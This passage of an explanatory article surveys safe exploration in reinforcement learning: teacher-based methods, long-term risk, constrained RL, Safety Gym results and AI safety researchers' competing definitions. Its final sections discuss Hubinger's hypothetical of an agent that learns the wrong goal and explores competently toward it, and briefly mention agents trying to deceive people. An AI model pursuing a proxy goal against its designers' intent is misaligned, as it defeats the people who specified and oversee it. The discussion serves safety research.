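With θ at 0.3, the teacher does nothing when the nearest case is 0.29 away and takes over completely at 0.31. By then the helicopter may already be falling, and the teacher can only delay the crash. García, Fernández and colleagues therefore introduced a successor in 2013, PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning), in which the probability that the teacher acts rises smoothly with distance instead of jumping at a threshold. The teacher may then step in while there is still time to recover.

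PR-SRL, as described in 2019, also merges the two stages. The agent starts with an empty store, and the teacher chooses every action at first, then fewer as the store fills. García and Fernández report that in the helicopter and business tasks, it can avoid all crashes and bankruptcies during learning without making the final policy worse. Both tasks were again simulated, and the method still assumes a safe teacher and fairly smooth dynamics.

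### Immediate and long-term risk

A gradual threshold gives an earlier warning, but it is still based only on the current state. The survey distinguishes this immediate risk from long-term risk, the chance that the agent's present course will end badly many steps later. Teacher advice reduces immediate risk from the first episode. To address long-term risk, Geibel and Wysotzki estimate the probability of reaching an error state, but the agent must first learn this estimate from actual failures, which took about 3,000 flights on the helicopter.

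García and Fernández suggest having the teacher act either when a state is unfamiliar or when the estimated long-term risk is too high, but they leave this combination as an open problem. One difficulty, which they do not spell out, is that a good teacher prevents the failures from which the agent would learn to estimate long-term risk. Having too few failures can prevent this learning, as in their business experiment, where there were too few bankruptcies for Geibel and Wysotzki's method to learn its risk function.

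Hao and colleagues define long-term safety more precisely. They call a state safe if it breaks no constraint now, and feasible if the agent's policy will never break one from then on. For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so its current state is safe but not feasible, because it will hit the wall.

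Hao and colleagues' method learns a score that measures how far a state is from being feasible. In the simplest case, where nothing is random and a state is either safe or unsafe, the score is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ at 0.99, a violation 10 steps away scores 0.90 and one 100 steps away scores 0.37. If no violation ever occurs, the score is 0. When a change to the policy that would raise the return conflicts with one that would lower this score, the method removes the conflicting part of each and combines the rest. Hao and colleagues prove that a small enough step in the combined direction improves both the return and the score if the agent can calculate the two original changes exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them.

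On a simulated braking task, the method's policy stopped in time from all 15 starting points, and its average cost was 1.05% above the best possible. An older constrained method also stopped in time from every starting point, but its cost was 39.44% above the best possible. Three other methods each failed from at least one starting point. The method learns its score from simulated violations, so it handles long-term risk but doesn't protect the agent early in training.

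### Guarantees during learning

Other recent work assumes more prior knowledge and proves more about the learning period. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) consider an agent that has learned one task safely and must adapt to another. The designer supplies a function that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step. The method uses this function to calculate a range for each of the neural network's parameters, so that any network within those ranges chooses safe actions on the original task. Any learning algorithm can then update the network, as long as it moves each parameter back into its range after every update.

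In two grid worlds, including a frozen lake with holes in the ice, this method kept the agent safe on the original task while it adapted well to the new one. A common alternative, which only penalizes changes to important parameters, did not preserve the safe behaviour. The guarantee covers only the original task, and only the action that the network ranks highest, so a random exploratory action could still be unsafe. This is narrower than the phrase "provably safe policy updates" in the paper's subtitle might suggest.

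Vignola and colleagues come closer to the strict demand. They require the policy used in every learning episode to keep its expected cost under a limit, and they prove that their method does this with high probability. The agent keeps a set of sampled models of how the environment might behave and uses only policies that meet a tightened limit in all of them. It must also gather enough new information in each episode, which gradually narrows the range of plausible models and allows less cautious policies.

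The proof works if at least one sampled model is close to reality. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 samples give a 95% chance that at least one is. A formal guarantee can require a very large number of samples, but Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. They report safe and efficient learning in simulation and on a real robot.

The method avoids the prior-knowledge argument by making strong assumptions. The designer must have an initial model with a known error bound and at least one policy that is safe in every environment the model allows. The limit applies to the expected cost of each episode, so an episode's actual cost can still exceed it.

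## What AI safety researchers mean by safe exploration

AI safety researchers have drawn on the 2015 survey mainly for its coverage of safety during learning, which they call safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems. It calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five and refers readers to García and Fernández's survey and one other instead of reviewing the literature at length.

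"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists safe exploration as one of five problems. The designer has written down the correct objective, unlike in some of the other problems, but the agent knows too little to foresee what its actions will do. The paper's example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

### Dangers that nobody listed

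Engineers can often avoid the problem by hard-coding a rule. For example, a learning helicopter can switch to a fixed climbing routine when it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubt that it will work for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, because nobody could list every possible failure in advance.

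Of the survey's methods, this affects Geibel and Wysotzki's, which needs a list of error states, more than Moldovan and Abbeel's, which does not.

Asking a person to approve risky actions can fail for a different reason if the agent explores too often for people to keep up or too fast for them to judge. The ε-greedy helicopter from earlier takes about 600 random actions in a full flight, so a supervisor would have to check three million actions over 5,000 flights. The agent therefore has to decide which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. García and Fernández's PI-SRL addresses both problems by handing control to the teacher whenever the current state is far from every remembered one. This is workable when twelve numbers describe the state, but it is much less clear what "far" would mean for a power grid.

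Better exploration methods could also be more dangerous. Some follow one exploratory plan over many steps instead of adding random actions, and Amodei and colleagues point out that consistently following a bad plan may do more harm than making random mistakes.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a goal that is less strict than a constraint. Exploration should not have bad or irreversible consequences "that outweigh the long-term value of exploration", so harm is acceptable if the agent learns enough from it. Most later work set limits on harm instead of weighing it against the value of exploration.

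### A robot on an island

Amodei and colleagues also suggested building a set of toy environments with many different kinds of pitfall. At DeepMind, Leike, Martic and colleagues built something similar for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), using small grids that each test one safety problem. They cite the survey for "the safe exploration problem", which they describe as building agents that respect safety constraints both in normal operation and during the initial learning period. This description requires safety in both periods, whereas García and Fernández's definition uses "and/or", so a method that makes only the final policy safe does not solve this problem.

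In the island test, a robot must walk to a goal without touching the surrounding water. It isn't waterproof, so stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. Separately from the points, it receives its distance in grid steps from the nearest water, and this distance must stay above zero throughout learning.

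Leike and colleagues used the island to train two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which rely on neural networks. Each algorithm trained for a million steps per run, and the results exclude the worst quarter of 20 runs. Neither algorithm could use the distance reading, so both ignored it. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. A test of only the finished policies would have found few problems.

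The test is easier than the problem Amodei and colleagues described, because the designers have already identified the danger and given the robot a sensor for it. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, addressed what they call the hardest version, in which the agent does not know at first which states are unsafe. A person gives feedback on behaviour the agent has only imagined, so the agent can learn that a ditch is bad without driving into one. The knowledge still comes from outside, as in the methods that rely on a teacher, but the person only has to recognize the danger when it appears, rather than think of it beforehand.

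Leike and colleagues classify safe exploration as a robustness problem, one in which the reward the agent receives matches what its designers want. In specification problems, the two differ. They suggest that specification problems deserve higher priority, because an agent already has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, which reduce its reward, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. This argument is weaker for safe exploration than for their other robustness problems, because an agent that ignores the distance reading has no reason to avoid water until the water has broken it at least once.

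### The case for constraints

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration. They expected that simulators would be inadequate for systems that interact with people, so developers would have to train agents in the real world. They counted more than crashes as harm. A question-answering system, for example, should not give false answers about medical emergencies, even while it is learning.

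"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes García and Fernández's survey as a taxonomy of approaches to safe exploration, although many of the survey's methods aim only at a safe final policy. The paper also rejects several of the survey's criteria. Its main principle is that the designer should specify safety separately from task performance. If a single reward covers both, the designer has to choose how heavily to penalize danger and cannot check that choice before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not make the agent safe during training.

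Ray and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to define safety by the return alone, whether through its variance, a minimum value or some other measure of risk. This view rules out Heger's worst-case criterion and Geibel's minimum expected return. The tank in Geibel and Wysotzki's experiments supports this view, since an agent could earn a perfect return on every run while ignoring the tank's level. But the objection is weaker when the reward includes the harm. If the agent loses 1,000 points for a crash, as in the earlier helicopter example, a worst-case criterion does account for crashes.

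They also reject reversibility, the idea behind Moldovan and Abbeel's method, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot that glues two parts together shouldn't have to be able to undo its work. This is a fair criticism of reversibility as a definition of safety, but reversibility can protect against dangers that nobody included in a cost function.

Separating reward from cost does not by itself make learning safe. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the standard constrained model defines which policies are acceptable, but not how an agent can stay within the limits while exploring. They left that to the algorithms and built a benchmark to compare them.

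### What Safety Gym measured

The Safety Gym benchmark has three simulated robots: a simple point-shaped one, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has three tasks, which are reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. Each combination of robot and task has three difficulty levels. The easiest level has no dangers and is for debugging, so 18 environments have constraints. The dangers include forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode so that an agent cannot memorize a safe route.

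An unsafe step has a cost of 1 and any other step a cost of 0. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the agent should average no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode. Ray and colleagues trained each of five algorithms three times per environment, with a different random seed each time. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore costs. Their Lagrangian versions add a penalty that adjusts during training, and CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) calculates a new penalty at each update. The scores below are averages over the 18 environments, relative to ordinary PPO. Violation is how far the final policy exceeds the limit, and cost rate is the fraction of all training steps that were unsafe.

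| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO earned much more but mostly failed to meet the limit. This was surprising because Achiam had introduced CPO two years earlier with results that favoured it over Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors that the harder environments exposed. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that no score is the best its method could achieve.

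PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both failed on Doggo, which the averages don't show. Their returns there were 0.0 and 0.054, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk. Both had very low violation scores, but these don't show that the robot can work safely, because it got almost nothing done.

The limit is also generous for a test of safe learning. The point robot and the car trained for ten million steps each, so an agent that kept exactly to 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 would take 250,000 unsafe steps during training. When OpenAI released the benchmark in *Safety Gym* (2019), it suggested that a self-driving car might learn to avoid accidents without having any. The algorithms in the table could not do that. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods that use neither a model of the environment nor stored past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

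Cost rate counts what happens during training, which a test of the final policy would miss, but a long safe period can offset an unsafe start. An agent that takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none in the next nine million ends with a rate of 0.01, well under the 0.025 that corresponds to the limit. Adding up costs can also hide how bad each incident was. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones, and they propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps instead. A robot that brushes the edge of a forbidden area 25 separate times has the same total cost as one that sits in the middle of it for 25 steps, but their longest unsafe stretches are 1 step and 25 steps.

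The 2019 scores are now outdated. Hao and colleagues, for example, tested their 2026 method on a later benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium. Researchers are still building new benchmarks of this kind. *CRAX*, by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, keeps the constrained formulation and addresses the complaint that safety benchmarks with realistic 3D physics run too slowly for large experiments.

### Do constraints only move the alignment problem?

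Some AI safety researchers doubted that constraints addressed the main difficulty. They were more concerned with alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. A reward function can look right and still lead to harmful behaviour, and so can a cost function. If the designer forgets to assign a cost to some kind of harm, the constraints don't stop the agent from causing it. On this view, constrained RL just moves the alignment problem from the reward to the costs. Much alignment research tries to avoid hand-written specifications by learning what people want from their choices or feedback.

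Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the two approaches are compatible, because methods that learn a reward from human data can learn a cost in the same way. Safe RLHF later learned a cost from human data to train a language model, which supports that part of their reply.

They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks. An agent learns little about assembling one product from a reward for assembling another, but a cost for hitting people applies whatever the agent is building. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in 2016 about side effects, such as knocking over furniture, which are bad in many tasks. The idea is plausible, though some costs would need exceptions. A cost for pushing people, for example, should not apply when a robot pushes someone out of the way of a car.

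The reply shows that constraints can be useful to alignment researchers, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a learned cost function can also miss a harm that never appeared in the human data. Ray and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they recommend research on combining constraints with learned specifications.

### Exploring in pursuit of the wrong goal

The alignment objection concerns a mistake in what the designer specifies. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification, and its exploration will then serve that goal. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in two posts in the winter of 2019–20. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2020 Newsletter* lists the second post as a clarification of the first.

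Hubinger began with the difference between fixed and learned exploration. ε-greedy exploration adds random actions to a policy, so an engineer can consider the safety of the policy and the effect of the random actions separately. In many newer methods, a single learned policy does everything, including exploring, so the engineer can no longer separate the two.

An agent with a goal of its own will explore when that helps it reach the goal. Suppose a designer trains an agent to reach the end of a maze, and a green arrow always marks the end. The agent may learn to look for green arrows instead. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it may explore competently until it finds the arrow. It has no reason to test whether the designer wanted it to reach the arrow or the end of the maze, so exploration would make it better at pursuing its goal without improving the goal itself.

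A commenter replied that Hubinger was discussing a different problem from the one machine learning researchers call safe exploration. Those researchers usually mean that the agent must not make a mistake, even by accident, so ε-greedy is unsafe because a random action can lead it into a trap. The commenter took Hubinger to mean that an exploring agent should not be trying to deceive or hurt people, and thought the two problems were almost unrelated and should not share a name. Hubinger had no strong feelings about the name but maintained that how a model explores raises problems beyond accidental mistakes.

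In the second post, Hubinger argued that "accidental mistake" is unclear. To an engineer, any unintended failure is an accident, which would make safe exploration cover most of AI safety. Defining an accident as a failure the agent did not intend makes sense only for agents that have intentions, and an agent that avoids such failures is simply more capable. Hubinger preferred to define the field by a conflict within training. An agent sometimes has to do badly in one episode to gather information that helps in later ones, and safe exploration research tries to make this less damaging.

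The commenter defended the engineer's point of view for systems of the time. Training a self-driving car without a single collision is a clear enough goal, and an engineer can use outside knowledge to work towards it. García and Fernández's error states work the same way, since a helicopter crash is an error whatever the agent is trying to do. But the commenter agreed with Hubinger that the definition stops making sense for very powerful systems, because it depends on an engineer who can judge the whole system from outside.

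Hubinger also regarded constraints as mostly part of the objective, written in a slightly different form. On this view, constrained optimization is largely a way to specify what the designer wants and only partly a technique for safe exploration. This is close to the alignment objection, though Hubinger was classifying constrained optimization more than criticizing it.

### How the meanings differ

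The table compares these uses with the survey's. The entry for Hubinger refers to the problem in the first post, where an agent explores in pursuit of the wrong goal.

| | Who specifies the danger | What counts as harm | Can the agent's aims be at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández | The designer or a teacher, or a general measure of risk | Damage, injury, financial loss or poor returns | No, the reward is taken as correct |
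| Amodei and colleagues | Nobody can do so completely | Any serious result of an exploratory action | Not in this problem |
| Leike and colleagues | The designer, through a distance reading | A broken robot | Not in this problem |
| Ray and colleagues | The designer, or people whose feedback trains a cost function | Physical, psychological or informational harm | Yes, if the reward or costs are wrong |
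| Hubinger | Nobody needs to | Whatever follows from pursuing the wrong goal | Yes, this is the main concern |

Even researchers who agree about the agent's aims disagree about what safe exploration covers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean as an example of negative side effects, which it treats as a separate problem from safe exploration. In Safety Gym, touching a vase can count towards the cost that measures safe exploration. The 2015 definition doesn't make this distinction, since avoiding vases is a safety constraint in both cases.

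The last column matters more because an agent can be safe in one sense and not in the other. A helicopter agent with the right goal may crash on its first flight because it doesn't yet know what the controls do. The maze agent may never touch a wall while it learns and still end up looking for green arrows. García and Fernández's methods could help with the helicopter, but the maze agent has made no error that a teacher, a cost limit or a list of error states would catch.
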